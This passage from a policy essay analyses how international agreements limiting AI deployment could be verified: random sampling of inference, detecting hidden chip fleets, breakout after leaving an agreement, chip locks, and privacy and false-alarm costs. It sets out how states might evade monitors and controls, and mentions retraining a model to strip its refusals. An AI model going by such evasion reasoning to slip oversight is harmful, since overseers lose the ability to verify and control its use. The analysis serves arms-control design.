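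Random checks are better at catching persistent cheating than a single lapse. In the main case of 20 copies per chip, China's declared chips would generate about 172 trillion tokens a day, or 17 billion outputs of 10,000 tokens each. If inspectors checked a million of those outputs every day, a state that used a covert model for a million tokens, the allowance for one attempt at an open mathematical problem, would have a 0.6 per cent chance of being caught. If it made a thousand attempts, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Cankaya makes the general point that a state trying to stay hidden has to succeed every time, because a single detection exposes it.

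### How much of this works today

None of these systems has yet proved itself against a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the job in two: inspectors must confirm that declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden sites. It proposes six fairly independent sources of evidence:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
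- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could start on the last three with little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work on a small, loyal team. According to the paper, states could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have done much more work on them. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so even a complete system would not be designed to detect a hundred chips running for a week.

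In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate types of agreement by whether states could verify them. They judge that rules on what data centres compute aren't verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. Their plan involves special hardware in each data centre and a jointly checked site for confidential computing. They think verification of AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even after five years, which fits the earlier finding that a drone's computer is too small and common for inspectors to track.

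Expert estimates for developing hardware that would check AI chips from within range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Five years is therefore best treated as a hopeful estimate for a well-funded programme.

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and rates each on a four-point scale, from speculative to deployable now. Fifteen are rated deployable now, which at first appears more encouraging. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five and rated the other two one step lower.

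The top rating means only that a major company already uses the underlying technology. Most of that technology exists to help a company control its customers, and it isn't adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because the state can retrain the model to remove its refusals and controls the computers that keep the logs. This doesn't contradict Harack and colleagues, who assume that states would build new equipment the operator doesn't control.

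### When a limit on deployment helps

A limit on deployment helps only against uses that need more chips than the detection floor. If a use needs only 100 chips and inspectors can't reliably find a fleet of 10,000, the state can ignore the limit. The table applies this test to the uses examined in earlier sections. "Enough" means only that the fleet has enough compute. The model may still fail at the task.

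| Use of the covert model | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hard problems, forecasts and advice | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Training small models for drones | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Searching for software flaws | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Attacking 10,000 poorly defended organisations in a month | Perhaps enough | Probably enough | Enough | Enough |
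| Running as many research agents as Anthropic does now | Too few | Perhaps enough | Enough | Enough |
| Overtaking the leading AI laboratories | Too few | Too few | Probably too few | Perhaps enough, after a decade or more |
| Monitoring China's population, with one copy per 100 people | Too few | Too few | Too few | Not quite enough |
| Adding 1 per cent to China's output | Too few | Too few | Too few | Enough only on generous assumptions |
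| **Would inspectors find the fleet?** | Probably not | Perhaps not | Probably, within a few years | Very likely |

A limit on deployment is close to useless against the first three uses and weak against cyber campaigns. For the last three uses, the state would need a fleet that inspectors could probably find. If the compute needed for a use falls threefold a year, the use moves about one column to the left every two years, so a limit that works now may not work for long.

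But the table assumes the state can use only its hidden chips. If nobody checks what declared data centres run, the state could also use all 2 million of its declared chips, enough for 40 million copies in the main case, and attempt everything in the table. Checks on declared data centres are therefore useful even though they can't find hidden sites, because they cut the chips available for the covert model by a factor of 20 or more.

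The reduction matters most for AI research. Wide economic use would probably expose a covert model, and a government can monitor its own citizens with permitted models. But a state laboratory could run a million research agents in a declared data centre, and from outside they would look like ordinary commercial work. With a hidden fleet of 10,000 chips, it could run at most 200,000 agents, and only if it did no experiments.

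### If the state stops hiding

The state might decide to leave the agreement and run the model openly on its declared chips. The weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit link can transmit in 14 minutes. Engineers would have to adapt the software to different chips, but a state that had prepared could probably have the model running on most of its fleet within days. If it had been using 10,000 hidden chips, it would then have 200 times as many copies.

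In arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to build a banned weapon after it openly breaks the rules. A state that left an AI agreement without a secretly trained model would first have to train a model. On 100,000 H100s, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about a month, and the experiments and reinforcement learning around it would take longer. Other governments would have at least that long to negotiate, impose sanctions or restart their own training, but only days if the state already had the model.

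Inspectors need to detect secret training early, even if they are confident that no large hidden fleet exists. A state could train a covert model, store it on a disk and not run it until the day it leaves the agreement, so there would be no secret inference to find. It could then run the model on its declared fleet. The threat would depend on the size of that fleet, and the estimates for hidden fleets would be far too low.

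The other parties could respond by running their own models for longer. If the United States still has about ten times China's computing capacity, then by Ord's rule of thumb it might match a covert model trained on up to five times as much compute as the permitted ones, at least on many tasks. Breakout is most dangerous when the covert model is much further ahead than that, or is good at tasks where extra inference doesn't help. It is also mainly a concern with states that have many declared chips, because a small country with 5,000 has little to gain from using them openly.

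Inspectors stationed in a data centre can report a breakout but can't prevent it, because the state can simply expel them. Physical control of the chips would do more, and could take several forms:

- **Chips abroad.** The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. It has sensitive checks in mind, but the same arrangement could hold ordinary chips. If three quarters of China's declared chips were in places it couldn't seize, a breakout would give it 500,000 instead of 2 million.
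- **Locks on the chips.** Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can restrict which other chips it communicates with, inside a case that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A lock doesn't have to last forever to be useful. If a state needed six months to remove it, the other parties would have six months to respond.
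- **Fewer chips.** MIRI's draft says that if governments dismantled AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft nevertheless lets chips remain, to preserve the benefits of existing models.

Inference-only chips, another idea on Scher and Thiergart's list, would make things worse in this one respect. They would stop a state from training a model after it left the agreement, but they would be ideal for running one it already had.

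### Privacy, secrets and lost civilian use

The strongest objection to monitoring deployment is that it threatens users' privacy. Inference records contain medical questions, legal advice and business plans, whereas a training run reveals a company's methods. Ansari notes that checking individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than checking training runs, and that the law on this is underdeveloped.

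The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would apply only to specialised chips. It argues that an H100 costs $40,000, so nobody has one in a phone or a cheap laptop, and that combining hundreds of smaller chips works badly. This is a good answer to the fear of needing a licence to own a computer, but not to the worry about queries, because someone who asks a chatbot a question from an ordinary phone is using a data-centre chip.

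Inspectors would do better to check a random sample than to read billions of conversations. If covert work takes up 0.5 per cent of declared chip time, about 920 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including some of it. In Cankaya's design, inspectors don't read even the sampled conversations, because the sealed computer reports only whether the output matched. This privacy would be harder to preserve if the agreement also banned particular uses, because verification would then require judging what each person was trying to do.

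Companies also worry about trade secrets. Cankaya's design keeps confidential data inside the monitored site, but it is a working draft, and rival governments on both sides would be trying to attack the system. Model weights are too large to leak quickly through a low-bandwidth channel, but the idea behind a new algorithm might fit in a page of text, which could leak quickly.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object most. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state that proves its compliance may reveal something that makes it less safe. Exempting military data centres would be a serious mistake, though governments will be tempted to do it. If the exempt sites held 5 per cent of China's declared chips, China would have 100,000 chips for its covert model and no need to hide any of them.

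The financial cost is more manageable. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At $30,000 a chip, 2 million chips are worth $60 billion, so those limits would be $6 billion and $600 million. Civilian users would also lose some computing time to recomputation and memory clearing. A list of permitted models could be a greater burden, because companies often adapt models for their own work and each version might need approval.

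False alarms could do more damage than any of these costs. If hardware faults make one in a million checks of an honest party fail, inspectors who make a million checks a day will find an average of one apparent violation a day. At 920 checks a day, they would find one about every three years. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence, and wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

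Verification could also concentrate power, because whoever can switch off a country's chips can also switch off its hospitals' software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, although that would slow the response to a breakout.

Sampled checks on large declared data centres, including military ones, are the easiest to justify because they deny a state with a covert model far more chips than it could hide. Monitoring small clusters or the content of individual queries is much harder to justify, because it would affect far more people and the state could avoid it by using a hundred hidden chips.
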